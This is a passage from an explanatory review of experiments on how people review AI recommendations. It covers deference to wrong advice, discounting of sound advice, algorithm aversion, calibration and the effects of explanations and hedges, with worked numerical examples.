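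The researchers used an unreliable AI because following AI advice is usually rational, which makes it hard to tell when someone follows it too much. But participants did not know the AI was unreliable on these questions. Under the payment rule, it makes sense to answer whenever you think you have a better than 50% chance of being right, and many people may have believed an AI answering film trivia met that bar. They would then have overestimated the AI rather than failed to think. Nobody has tested whether people stop saying "I don't know" to the same degree when the advice is usually right. The amounts at stake were also tiny, so the experiments are weak evidence of how a reviewer who could lose a licence would behave.

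Feedback doesn't always correct too high an opinion of an AI. In two experiments in *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (2026), physicians treated fictitious patients whom an AI had labelled as highly or less sensitive to a drug. The labels were wrong, because the drug worked equally well in both groups in the first experiment and did nothing for anyone in the second. In both experiments, physicians gave the drug more often to the patients labelled highly sensitive and rated it as more effective for them, even though they saw which patients recovered.

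Digital Health Insights' *Research suggests that doctors trust AI over evidence* (2026) calls this "professional laziness", which seems unfair. If a doctor treats almost everyone in one group and many of them recover, the drug looks effective, and the doctor has seen too few untreated patients to learn otherwise. Following the recommendation made it harder for the physicians to discover that it was wrong.

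### A court where reviewers caught most mistakes

The clearest recent evidence that reviewers can catch an AI's errors comes from debt collection. When a company sues someone over a debt and the person doesn't respond, a California court can grant a "default judgment" after checking that the company's papers meet the legal requirements. In Los Angeles, court attorneys spend about four minutes on each case. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026) audited 188 cases in which the court had granted judgment. They found that 4% had defects that should have prevented judgment altogether and another 10% had inconsistencies that should have reduced the amount, so human review without AI was evidently not a strong safeguard.

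Worledge and colleagues worked with the court to build an assistant from the language model GPT-4.1. For each requirement, it recommends "satisfied" or "not satisfied" and quotes the passages it relied on, with links to the original pages. The researchers trained 66 law students to review the cases and randomly assigned them to work with or without the assistant. Each student had up to ten minutes for each of 12 cases.

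Averaged over the seven requirements, students were right about 88% of the time without the assistant and 94% with it, and they took about a quarter less time with it. The assistant alone scored about 93%, so the students with AI passed both tests of a review step, though their lead over the assistant was not statistically significant. They caught most of its mistakes but accepted some wrong recommendations on points that unaided students had judged correctly. Overall, they gained more from its right recommendations than they lost from these wrong ones.

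The most likely explanation is that checking was easy. If the assistant gives the date of the last payment and links to the page, a student can check whether the date is there. The doctors in the heart study had no such quick check, because verifying that a murmur was present would itself have been a diagnosis. Citations don't always make checking easy, as Chanda and colleagues' results show. A textbook passage can be about the right disease without settling which answer is correct, whereas the payment date on a bank record is the fact in dispute.

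The assistant did not help students find gaps in the record of who had owned the debt, which takes more reasoning to assess than the other requirements. Six cases had such gaps, and students found half of them whether or not they used the assistant. Students also had more than twice as much time as court attorneys have, and used the assistant for only an afternoon's worth of cases. Attorneys know the work better, but they might check less after months of seeing mostly good recommendations. Worledge and colleagues are planning a year-long study in the court.

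### What makes deference more likely

Marcoccia and colleagues randomly assigned payments for accuracy, and even small payments made people rely less on wrong advice. Because of the random assignment, this is some of the best evidence on what influences deference. Most other influences that researchers name have weaker support, at least for present-day AI.

One of the better-supported explanations for this deference is that recommendations can be hard to check. Romeo and Conti cite an earlier review, which covered conventional software and concluded that people more often trust automation too much when its output is harder to verify. The court study fits this conclusion but does not establish it, because all the assisted students received the same citations. A direct test would compare reviewers who receive citations with reviewers who receive only the recommendations.

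The earlier reviews also list time pressure and heavy workload as causes of automation bias, but none of the trials described here varied the time available. The heart study does show that reviewers can defer without being rushed, since its doctors could replay each recording as often as they wanted.

The most direct evidence on long sessions is that reviewers caught fewer errors as a coding session went on. In the heart study, the accuracy of reviewers who first judged without the AI did not noticeably fall over 40 recordings, so the effect may depend on how monotonous the work is or how rarely anything goes wrong.

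Reviewers probably also defer more when errors are rare. According to the earlier reviews, people who see a system as highly reliable often stop evaluating its output critically. This is still an inference for the trials above, because none of them isolated how the error rate affects deference to wrong advice. In the Pakistani trial, one group's recommendations contained errors in half the cases, while the other group's contained none and so gave it no wrong advice to follow. Schlicker and colleagues changed the error rate over time, but in the same order for everyone.

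People with little confidence in their own judgement seem to defer more. In the heart study, confidence fell while accuracy held up, but the researchers did not manipulate confidence, and they describe their explanation as exploratory. Less experienced people also seem to defer more. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an older experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. The least experienced rated about 80% correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82% and 46%. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* also reports that junior trainees and non-specialists agree with wrong output more often. But experience brings both skill and confidence, so these comparisons can't show which of the two protects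 people from deferring to wrong recommendations.

An advertised accuracy figure may make these problems worse, but the heart study can't show whether it did, because every participant saw the 96% figure. The advice experiments offer some support, since people gave more weight to advisors whom the experimenters had described favourably. The system the doctors used was also wrong more often than the 96% figure implied, from the first block onwards. A hospital that quotes a developer's validation result to its staff may likewise overstate the system's accuracy if its own patients or equipment differ from those in the validation.

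## When reviewers discount sound recommendations

Reviewers also reject recommendations they should have accepted. The physicians in Chanda and colleagues' study did this more often than they switched from a right answer to the AI's wrong one.

Reviewers have three likely reasons for discounting sound recommendations. They may discount all outside advice, as people in the judge-advisor experiments usually did. They may give a recommendation less weight because it comes from a machine, which psychologists call algorithm aversion. Or they may have information that the AI lacks, in which case they are often right to follow it less.

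An organisation needs to know why its reviewers discount sound recommendations before it tries to change their behaviour. Showing them how well the AI performs might help if they mistrust machines, but probably not if they would discount a colleague's advice just as much. If they are relying on knowledge that the AI lacks, pressing them to accept its recommendations could make decisions worse.

### A test that would separate the causes

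Researchers could separate these causes by giving all reviewers the same recommendations. They would tell half the reviewers that the recommendations come from software, and the other half that they come from an equally accurate colleague. Within each half, some reviewers would get only the information the AI had, and the rest would also get other facts, such as a patient's history. Everyone would answer before and after seeing each recommendation.

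Reviewers averse to machines would switch less often when the recommendation is labeled "software". Reviewers who discount all advice would switch too rarely under both labels, even without extra facts. Reviewers who use private knowledge well would switch less only when they have the extra facts, and the recommendations they reject would more often be wrong. Several experiments have carried out parts of this design.

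### The dispute over machine advice

The term "algorithm aversion" comes from *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015), which examines why forecasters often prefer a human's predictions to those of a more accurate statistical model. In one version of the experiment, the task was to rank US states by number of departing airline passengers. Some participants first saw how well the model or a human had done. All participants then chose whether the model's or a human's forecasts would determine their pay. Those who had seen the model perform were less likely to choose it, even if they had seen it beat the human. Dietvorst and colleagues concluded that people lose confidence in an algorithm faster than in a person who makes the same mistake.

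This isn't evidence that people distrust algorithms in general, although many later writers cited it as such. Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) pointed out in *Algorithm appreciation* that participants who had seen no past performance chose the model more often than they chose themselves or another person.

Logg and colleagues then tested the effect of the label. They asked 202 people to guess a man's weight from a photograph, gave them all the same advice, 163 pounds, and let them revise their guesses. Some participants believed that the advice came from an algorithm and others that it was the average guess of earlier participants. The weight of advice was 0.45 for the algorithm and 0.30 for the people. Participants also gave more weight to the algorithm when they predicted the chart positions of songs (0.37 against 0.21) and whether one stranger would be attracted to another (0.38 against 0.26).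 Logg and colleagues asked 119 researchers to predict the results of the attraction experiment, and on average the researchers expected participants to give more weight to the advice from people.

The man in the photograph weighed 164 pounds, and the advice was close enough that participants would have done best to copy it. They moved their estimates less than halfway towards it, whether it was labelled as human or machine advice. In this experiment, the general tendency to discount advice reduced their accuracy far more than any feeling about machines did.

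Two other results from Logg and colleagues are closer to a reviewer's situation. The preference for the algorithm weakened when the alternative was a person's own estimate instead of someone else's. National security professionals who made forecasts regularly also gave algorithmic advice less weight than lay people did, which made their forecasts less accurate. This difference could equally reflect the experts' mistrust of machines or their confidence in themselves.

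The two sets of findings are compatible. People may start out with a good opinion of algorithms and lose it when they see one fail. If so, reviewers who learn about the AI's errors over months of work would become more like Dietvorst and colleagues' participants than Logg and colleagues'. But in many jobs, reviewers rarely find out which recommendations were wrong.

*AI aversion or appreciation?* (2025), a meta-analysis of 442 effect sizes from 163 studies with 82,078 participants, offers a broader explanation for the conflicting findings. It proposes that people prefer AI to humans when they think the AI is more capable and see no need for the decision to be tailored to an individual. When both conditions held, people favoured AI by an average of 0.27 standard deviations. Otherwise, they favoured humans by an average of 0.50 standard deviations.

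The second figure overstates aversion to machines themselves, because it includes cases in which people thought the AI was less capable, and it isn't a bias for people to prefer the advisor they think is better. The supplement to *AI Aversion or Appreciation?* gives separate results with eight outliers removed. When people saw the AI as more capable but wanted personal treatment, they still preferred humans by 0.43 standard deviations, although this estimate is based on only 27 effect sizes. This might describe a judge who accepts that a risk score predicts well on average but believes that each defendant deserves individual consideration.

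The framework is also only a rough guide to any single case. Even under the conditions that favour AI, the supplement's 80% prediction interval for a new study runs from −0.14 to 0.67, so some studies would find a preference for humans. The preference for AI was stronger in what people said than in what they did. None of the included studies is later than 2022, so they provide little evidence about present-day language models.

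A more recent experiment also found that people can trust an AI advisor more without following its advice more. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, 2026), participants decided how much of a possible £97 lottery prize to give to charity, either without advice or after discussing it with ChatGPT-5.5 or another participant. They rated the chatbot 0.92 standard deviations more trustworthy than the human advisors, but average donations did not differ significantly: £25.80 after talking to the chatbot, £28.30 after talking to a person and £30.40 with no advice. The chatbot and the human advisors suggested almost the same amounts, so the experiment can't show whom people would follow if the two disagreed. It does show that asking reviewers how much they trust an AI would be a poor substitute for measuring what they do with its recommendations.

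Knowing how accurate an AI is doesn't necessarily change how people respond to it. Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid (2026), in *Learning from an Unknown DGP*, had 377 people judge from photographs whether someone was over 21. Participants estimated the probability, saw an AI's verdict, and could then revise their estimate. They moved towards the verdict by an average of 7 percentage points. They hardly moved when the verdict confirmed a view they held strongly, and moved furthest when it contradicted one. The researchers told about half the participants how the AI had been trained and how often it was right, and the same pattern appeared in both groups.

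### Radiologists who had a better AI and did no better

*Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026; first circulated in 2023) provides the most detailed evidence on how professionals combine an AI's judgement with their own. In the study, 227 radiologists read chest X-rays from 324 past patients at Stanford's hospitals. For each patient, they gave the probability of various abnormalities and said whether to treat or follow up.

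Agarwal and colleagues independently varied whether radiologists saw the AI's probabilities and whether they saw the patient's clinical history, which the AI did not have. Most radiologists read different patients under each of the four combinations. Two smaller groups, 68 radiologists in all, read the same patients with and without the AI, so the researchers could see how each person's assessment changed. They used the average opinion of five experienced chest radiologists as the correct answer. This measures agreement with experts rather than whether the patient was ill, but most of the medical conditions assessed have no definitive test.

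The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. Seeing its predictions moved their assessments towards it, closing about 18% of the average gap, but did not improve their accuracy on average. Seeing the clinical history did, reducing their average error by 4%. The AI dates from 2019, so the comparison between it and the radiologists is old, but it is still a puzzle why better predictions didn't help them.

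Gains and losses cancelled out in the average. Radiologists did better with the AI when it gave a very low probability of an abnormality, and worse when the probability it gave was in the uncertain middle range. The AI also helped when the radiologists had been unsure, but they did worse with it when they had been confident that there was no abnormality.

To explain this, Agarwal and colleagues fitted a model of how radiologists update their beliefs:

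final log-odds = b × evidence from the AI + d × log-odds from own reading

The odds of a disease are the chance that it is present divided by the chance that it is absent, and log-odds are the logarithm of the odds. The weight on the AI's prediction is b, and the weight on the radiologist's own reading is d. If the two were independent evidence, the best values of b and d would both be 1. The estimates were 0.26 for b and 0.88 for d, so the radiologists gave their own reading more than three times the weight they gave the AI.

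Suppose a radiologist puts the chance of a disease at 20%, which is odds of 1 to 4, and the AI supplies independent evidence that should multiply the odds by nine. The new odds should be 9 to 4, or a 69% chance. With the estimated weights, the radiologist would end up at only about 34%.

The AI made some readings worse because of correlation neglect. The radiologists treated its prediction as independent of their own reading, although both came largely from the same X-ray. Giving the AI too little weight would not explain the harm, because a radiologist who moves in the right direction but not far enough may fail to correct a mistake but won't make a new one.

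Suppose that 10% of patients have a condition and the AI puts one patient's chance at 30%. Someone who has not seen the X-ray should become more suspicious. But a radiologist who has seen a shadow on it and put the chance at 60% should usually become less suspicious, because the AI assessed the same shadow and gave a lower probability. A radiologist who counts the 30% as fresh evidence of disease will raise the estimate instead of lowering it. Agarwal and colleagues estimate that treating the AI's prediction as independent evidence implied a change in the wrong direction in 22.5% of assessments, and in these the AI increased the radiologists' errors.

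The estimated under-weighting depends on the model. In a version where radiologists allow for the overlap, the weight on the AI is 0.53 instead of 0.26, though that version fits the data worse. Some of the low weight may be a crude correction for the overlap, since evidence that partly repeats what one already knows should get less weight. But the correction is still wrong if radiologists apply it equally to predictions that repeat their own reading and predictions that add to it.

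Private knowledge is not a good explanation for why the radiologists under-used the AI, because they moved about as far towards its predictions with the clinical history as without it. This resembles naive advice weighting, although the history was only modestly useful, so they had little reason to respond very differently with it. Open hostility to machines also seems unlikely, as only 16% said in a survey afterwards that the AI was inaccurate. But the radiologists never saw the same predictions under a colleague's name, so the experiment can't separate a subtler aversion to machines from a tendency to discount any advice.

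Paying some radiologists for accuracy made no significant difference, but knowing how accurate they are may matter more. *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI* (Martin, 2026) reanalysed the experiment and found an average gain from the AI of about half a percentage point. Agarwal and colleagues note that radiologists whose confidence more closely matched their accuracy gained more. Among radiologists equally good at judging their own accuracy, the more accurate ones gained less, presumably because they had less to learn from the AI. These are correlations, so they don't prove that teaching radiologists to judge their own accuracy would help.

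### Letting people adjust the output

One proposed remedy for algorithm aversion is to give people some control. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2018) found that people were more willing to use an imperfect algorithm if they could modify its forecasts, even slightly. *Putting a human in the loop* (Sele and Chugunova, 2024) tested whether this control improves or worsens the final decisions.

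In one experiment, 292 people in Switzerland, mostly students, predicted how American high school students had ranked in a national maths test, using nine facts about each student. Participants chose whether to receive estimates from a statistical model or from another person, and knew that the two were equally accurate on average. One group had to submit the estimate they received, while the other could change it first and so acted as reviewers. Participants earned more for accurate predictions.

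People who could not change the model's estimate chose the model 66% of the time, and those who could change it chose the model 7 percentage points more often. But their changes made the predictions worse, with an average error of 18.0 percentiles, compared with 17.4 for the group that had to submit the estimate unchanged.

The reviewers changed 63% of the estimates, so they weren't rubber-stamping, but they didn't focus on the least accurate ones. They adjusted 60% of the estimates with the largest errors and 64% of the rest, and their adjustments were smaller when the errors were large. Sele and Chugunova conclude that the reviewers failed to act as an "emergency brake".

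This failure is less surprising given that the reviewers had the same nine facts as the model and never learned the right answers. The estimates were probably furthest off for students who had done much better or worse than their profiles suggested, and reviewers couldn't have identified those students from the profiles alone. A teacher who knew the students might have caught the errors. But extra knowledge doesn't guarantee better judgment, since most of the bail judges had it and still did worse than the algorithm.

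The study also tests the effect of labels, because the model's estimates and the human ones never differed by more than two percentiles. Reviewers adjusted both equally often and made slightly smaller changes to the model's. They showed no aversion to the algorithm, but their changes still made the predictions worse.

Whether the greater uptake is worth the loss of accuracy depends on what people would otherwise do. In this experiment the alternative was an equally accurate person, so getting more people to choose the model gained nothing. But if an organisation's staff would otherwise ignore an accurate tool and rely on much worse guesses, getting them to use it would be worth an extra error of 0.6 percentiles.

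### Do people and AI beat the better of the two?

People who use an AI's advice poorly may make worse decisions than the AI would alone. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) pooled 370 effect sizes from 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023 in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after receiving the AI's input, so most resemble a review step.

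On the two tests of a review step, people with AI generally did better than people alone, by 0.64 standard deviations, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better.

The result depended heavily on whether the people or the AI performed better alone. When the people did, the combination beat both, outperforming the people alone by 0.46 standard deviations. When the AI did, the combination fell short of the AI alone by 0.54 standard deviations.

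Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with an experiment that used the same design and an equally accurate AI for different tasks:

| Task | People alone | AI alone | People with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Classifying images of birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

The hotel result is what we would expect if people switched to the AI's answer in about 78% of disagreements without being able to tell who was right. In the bird task, people working with the AI were more accurate than either alone. Switching at a constant rate can't produce that result, so people must have switched more often when the AI was right. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust themselves. If so, review helps most where the reviewer is better than the AI, and such cases should become rarer as AI improves.

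Their update, *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), covers only generative AI. AI agents search for new studies and extract the results, and the researchers checked samples of 30 papers at each stage. By October 2026, the update included 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers. People with AI did better than people alone by 0.53 standard deviations. In the 171 comparisons that also tested the AI alone, people with AI did worse than the better of the person alone or the AI alone by 0.35 standard deviations.

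This shortfall is larger than in 2024, but the uncertainty ranges overlap, so it is not good evidence that people have become worse at using AI. The update also mixes accuracy with outcomes such as speed and creative quality, and many of its tasks are not reviews of recommendations. Still, it suggests that better AI alone has not solved the problem.

### How deference and discounting coexist

It may seem contradictory that people follow AI too much and too little. But a reviewer with one fixed tendency will do both. In the earlier example of an AI that is right in 90% of cases and a reviewer who is right in 80%, only the reviewer is right in 80 of 1,000 cases and only the AI in 180. If the reviewer switches to the AI's answer in the same share of both, the results are:

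| Switching share | Wrong recommendations adopted over a right judgement | Right recommendations rejected for a wrong judgement | Right decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 16 | 144 | 820 |
| 0.39 | 31 | 110 | 839 |
| 0.6 | 48 | 72 | 860 |
| 0.8 | 64 | 36 | 880 |

Every reviewer in the table both discounts sound recommendations and defers to wrong ones. Encouraging reviewers to trust the AI more reduces the first mistake but increases the second, and warning them about its errors does the reverse. To reduce both, reviewers have to switch to the AI's answer more often when it is right than when it is wrong.

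Whether people err more by ignoring correct advice or by following wrong advice seems to vary with ability. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), teams answered questions with help from two AI systems. Strong teams tended to underuse correct advice, weak teams tended to follow wrong advice too often, and teams in the middle struck the best balance. When both systems gave the same correct answer, teams switched to it 82% of the time, but they switched only 45% of the time when the systems disagreed, even if one of them was right.

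An experiment's design also affects whether people seem to follow advice too much or too little. In the film experiments by Marcoccia and colleagues, following the AI was almost always a mistake. In Logg and colleagues' experiment, the advice about the man in the photograph was off by only one pound, so departing from it was nearly always a mistake. Someone who followed advice half the time, whatever its quality, would look gullible in the film experiments and stubborn in the photograph experiment.

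## How stated confidence and explanations shift reliance

Reviewers can follow right recommendations more often than wrong ones only if they have some way to tell them apart. The AI can sometimes help by giving a confidence cue, which is any sign of how sure it is, such as a percentage beside the answer, a hedge like "I'm not sure, but", or a fluent explanation. These cues change how often people follow advice, but they improve decisions only if the AI is right more often when it seems surer.

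### Confident advisors

People tend to assume that a confident advisor is a knowledgeable one, which psychologists call the confidence heuristic. In *Trust, Confidence, and Expertise in a Judge-Advisor System* (2001), Sniezek and Van Swol found that decision-makers were more likely to follow advisors who expressed more confidence. In *Intuitive Evaluation of Likelihood Judgment Producers* (2004), Price and Stone had participants compare imaginary financial advisors who gave the probability that stocks would rise. Participants tended to prefer an advisor who gave overly extreme probabilities over one whose moderate probabilities matched how often the stocks rose, and they thought the more extreme advisor knew more.

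The heuristic of trusting confident people works when they usually do know more. When an advisor's confidence proves unfounded, people can trust the advisor less. In a study of witness testimony, *Calibration Trumps Confidence as a Basis for Witness Credibility* (Tenney et al., 2007), an error hurt a witness's credibility more if the witness had been sure of the mistaken statement than if the witness had been unsure. Afterwards, the less confident witness could seem more credible than the confident one.

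But people can correct their opinion of an advisor this way only if they learn of its errors, and many reviewers rarely do. They could therefore keep trusting an overconfident AI for a long time.

### Calibration

An AI is calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right. Of 100 answers that it gives with 80% confidence, about 80 should be right. If only 65 are right, the AI is overconfident. The usual measure sorts answers into groups by stated confidence and averages the gaps between confidence and accuracy:

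expected calibration error = sum over all groups of (share of answers in the group × gap between average confidence and accuracy)

Suppose an AI gives 100 answers with 90% confidence, of which 75 are right, and another 100 with 60% confidence, of which 60 are right. The gap between confidence and accuracy is 15 points in the first group and zero in the second, so the expected calibration error is their average, 7.5 points.

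An AI that is right in 90% of cases and shows "90%" every time is perfectly calibrated, but a reviewer can't use its percentages to find the errors. For that, its confidence must also be higher when it is right than when it is wrong, a property called discrimination. Researchers often measure discrimination as the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

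The earlier example can show how accurate confidence percentages help a reviewer. The AI is right in 90% of 1,000 cases and the reviewer in 80%, with independent errors. Suppose the AI shows 95% confidence in 800 of the cases and 70% in the other 200, and is right at those rates.

| Confidence shown | Cases | AI right | Only the AI right | Only the reviewer right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 800 | 760 | 152 | 32 |
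| 70% | 200 | 140 | 28 | 48 |

When the reviewer and the AI disagree and the AI shows 95% confidence, the AI is right 83% of the time. When they disagree and it shows 70%, the reviewer is right 63% of the time. A reviewer who always switches to the AI's answer at 95% and never at 70% gets 920 decisions right, 20 more than the AI alone. This reviewer's switching share, s, is 0.84 when the AI is right and 0.40 when it is wrong.

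Now suppose the AI is overconfident and shows 95% confidence in all 1,000 cases, although it is still right in only 70% of the difficult 200. A reviewer with the same rule accepts every recommendation, gets 900 decisions right and catches no errors. In the difficult cases, where the reviewer could have helped most, the reviewer gets 140 right but would have got 160 right without the AI.

### Experiments with displayed percentages

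Experiments give mixed results on whether seeing an AI's confidence percentages helps people. Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, tested these percentages on two kinds of problem, paying university students for each right answer. In one experiment, 100 students each attempted ten visual puzzles, choosing the shape that completed a pattern. They worked either alone or with an AI that was right on six of the ten.

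Students working alone got 24.6% right. The four groups with AI got between 53.5% and 60.5% right, with no significant differences among them. Students who saw the AI's probability for each option replaced 37.5% of its wrong answers with the right one, compared with 16.2% for those who saw a written explanation instead. This is weak evidence for showing percentages, because each group had just 20 students and the difference in error correction across the AI groups narrowly missed significance (p = 0.055). The probabilities and the explanations also came from different AI models, so one model's mistakes may have been easier to spot.

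The 16.2% figure has circulated as evidence that explanations mislead people. According to SmarterArticles' *When AI Should Not Explain Itself* (2026), the paper's first version was titled *The Persuasion Paradox* and claimed that fluent explanations systematically increase confidence and reliance. The August 2026 revision dropped that framing and concluded that no single form of support works everywhere.

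In the second experiment, 80 students answered ten logic questions from the US law school admission test with help from ChatGPT-5, which was again right on six. Students who saw its probabilities got 47.0% right, compared with 48.5% for those who saw only its answers. One likely reason the probabilities didn't help is that the model often gave very high ones to its wrong answers. Students agreed with only 55% of its right answers, so they weren't following it blindly. Both groups would have scored higher, at 60%, if they had accepted all its answers.

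Some evidence is more favourable. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2024 experiment by some of the same researchers in which people made better decisions when they saw how uncertain the AI was than when they saw only its prediction.

### Hedges and long answers

A language model assigns probabilities to possible answers internally, but it usually expresses its confidence to users only in words. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) measured how much information users lose this way. Across several experiments, 301 people read answers and explanations from GPT-3.5, PaLM2 or GPT-4o, all now old models, and estimated the chance that each answer was right. Some questions were specialist multiple-choice questions, and others were trivia.

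The models' internal probabilities distinguished right answers from wrong ones fairly well, with discrimination scores of about 0.75 to 0.78. People who read the models' ordinary explanations scored about 0.59 to 0.60, slightly better than guessing. On the multiple-choice questions, these readers also greatly overestimated the models' accuracy.

Steyvers and colleagues then had the models begin their answers with "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure", and varied the length of the explanations. Participants' confidence followed the wording closely and also rose with length, although the extra text didn't help them tell right answers from wrong ones. Their discrimination score was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 when they saw only the answer and a statement of confidence. People seem to have treated length as a sign that the answer was correct.

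To estimate the effect of honest wording, Steyvers and colleagues kept only the responses whose wording happened to match the model's internal confidence. With these responses, participants judged the model's accuracy better, but their own answers were no more accurate. They knew too little to correct an answer they doubted. Across the multiple-choice experiments, they chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right 39% of the time. A professional reviewer might make better use of wording that honestly conveys the model's uncertainty.

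Hedges can also improve decisions directly. In *"I'm Not Sure, But..."*, Kim and colleagues (2024) had 404 people answer medical questions, some of them with a fictional AI search engine. When its answers began with first-person hedges such as "I'm not sure, but", participants agreed with it less often and gave more accurate answers. Impersonal hedges such as "It's not clear, but" had weaker effects that were not statistically significant. *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (2025) cites this experiment and a later one as evidence that *reliable* expressions of uncertainty can improve trust, satisfaction and accuracy.

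The condition matters because a hedge on every answer doesn't show which ones are wrong. It would only make people switch less often, whether the recommendation was right or wrong. If our reviewer's switching share fell from 0.39 to 0.2 in both cases, right decisions would fall from 839 to 820 per 1,000. Models have more often hedged too little. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) found that language models systematically failed to express their uncertainty, which led people to rely on wrong answers.

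### The reviewer's own confidence

A given level of AI confidence is less likely to persuade a reviewer who is already sure of their own answer. In another experiment by Cohen and colleagues, 27 master's students solved visual puzzles and rated their confidence from 1 to 5 before they saw the AI's answer. When the two answers differed, students adopted the AI's in 81.8% of cases where they had rated their confidence 1 and 35.9% of cases where they had rated it 5.

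Going with whoever is surer can be a good rule. Suppose a reviewer is 80% sure that an insurance claim is valid, and the AI is 70% sure that it isn't. If valid and invalid claims are equally common and the two judgements rest on independent evidence, we can multiply the odds:

4/1 × 3/7 = 12/7

The claim is then 63% likely to be valid, and the reviewer should approve it. If the AI were 95% sure, the odds that the claim is valid would be 4/1 × 1/19, or a 17% chance, and the reviewer should reject it.

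The rule fails if either the reviewer or the AI is overconfident. If the reviewer feels 80% sure but is right only 60% of the time in such cases, the correct odds in the first example are 3/2 × 3/7, or a 39% chance that the claim is valid, so the reviewer should have switched but didn't. Something like this probably happened with the puzzles, where the students' confidence before seeing the AI's answer averaged 3.66 out of 5, but they were right only 37% of the time.

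The comparison has a further problem, because the AI's confidence can change the reviewer's. Research reviewed in *As Confidence Aligns* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2025) shows that when people make decisions together, their confidence levels tend to converge and stay closer afterwards. To test whether the same happens with an AI, Li, Yang and colleagues asked 270 people to predict from facts such as age and occupation whether someone earned more than $50,000. Participants made 40 predictions alone, 40 with an AI that was right 80% of the time and showed an average confidence of 80.4%, and another 40 alone.

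In the second stage, participants stated their confidence on each question before seeing the AI's answer. Even so, the average gap between their confidence and the AI's shrank by 0.42 standard deviations from the first stage. In the last stage, without the AI, the gap was still 0.30 standard deviations smaller than in the first. Participants' accuracy averaged about 64% and did not change significantly. A person whose confidence rose from 65% to around 80% would therefore have become overconfident without getting better at the task.

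Participants who learned after each question whether they had been right moved less towards the AI's level of confidence, and the gap between their confidence and the AI's was not significantly smaller in the last stage than at the start. Because everyone worked with the same AI, the experiment can't show how much participants' confidence would have changed with practice alone, or whether a less confident AI would have lowered it.

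If reviewers take on the AI's confidence, their own becomes a less reliable guide to when they should overrule it. Their confidence can also fall, as it did for the doctors who lost trust in themselves sooner than in a failing AI. Reviewers can also become more confident in the final answer even when it gets worse, as happened in the film experiments by Marcoccia and colleagues.

### Explanations as confidence cues

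Organisations often add explanations so that reviewers can judge the reasons for a recommendation. But an explanation can make people more confident without making them more accurate. The 27 students in Cohen and colleagues' experiment answered each puzzle three times: alone, after seeing the AI's answer, and after seeing either a written explanation or a heatmap of the parts of the image that most affected that answer.

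| | Alone | With the AI's answer | With the explanation or heatmap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 37.0% | 49.8% | 48.8% |
| Average confidence (1 to 5) | 3.66 | 3.61 | 3.81 |

Seeing the AI's answer improved participants' accuracy but not their confidence. The explanation raised their confidence slightly without improving accuracy, and that rise may be partly because they were seeing the same puzzle for the third time.

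In a larger experiment, Marusich and colleagues had 320 people predict others' incomes or whether students would pass a course. Everyone saw GPT-4o's predictions, either with no explanation or with one in a neutral, somewhat persuasive or extremely persuasive style. People followed the AI significantly more often with neutral explanations than with none, but accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups. Explanations seem to have increased reliance on wrong predictions at least as much as on right ones. The extremely persuasive style didn't increase reliance further, perhaps because people found its exaggerated language suspicious.

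Explanations may also draw attention away from the evidence. An eye-tracking study, *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026), found that participants who received explanations looked more at the explanations and less at the shift plan they were supposed to judge. They accepted no more recommendations and were no more confident in their decisions, although several said they valued the explanations. *The Role of Explanation Styles and Perceived Accuracy on Decision Making* (2025) also found that none of the explanation styles it tested significantly changed people's confidence. So explanations don't always act as confidence cues, and their effect probably depends on how fluent they are and whether people can judge the recommendation without them.

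### A field experiment with written reasons

The most detailed test of written reasons in a real selection process took place at MIT Solve, which runs competitions for start-ups working on social problems. Its staff first screen out about half the entries, and outside judges assess the rest. For *The Narrative AI Advantage?*, Lane, Boussioux and colleagues recruited 228 people to screen 48 of the 531 entries to MIT Solve's 2024 competition on health equity. Of these people, 72 were experts from MIT Solve's staff and network of reviewers, and 156 were students or recent graduates. Together they made 3,002 decisions.

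Screeners used five criteria to pass or fail each entry. Three were mostly factual, such as whether the product had reached the prototype stage. The other two called for more judgement, such as whether the entry was good enough to deserve an outside reviewer's time. A timer counted down two and a half minutes for each entry.

The researchers had GPT-4 assess every entry and explain its reasons in about 200 words. Each screener worked under two of three conditions, in random order: no recommendation, a bare recommendation to pass or fail, or a recommendation with its reasons. Screeners in every condition could open an AI-generated summary of the entry, so they had some help from AI even without a recommendation.

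GPT-4 recommended passing only 20 of the 48 entries, partly because the researchers had set its threshold so that it would reject more than half. Screeners without recommendations passed 68% of the entries they saw. This fell to 62% with bare recommendations and 57% with reasons. Their agreement with GPT-4 rose accordingly:

| Agreement with GPT-4 | No recommendation shown | Bare recommendation | Recommendation with reasons |
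|---|---|---|---|
| All entries | 54% | 73% | 75% |
| Entries it recommended passing | 78% | 88% | 88% |
| Entries it recommended failing | 38% | about 60% | about 65% |

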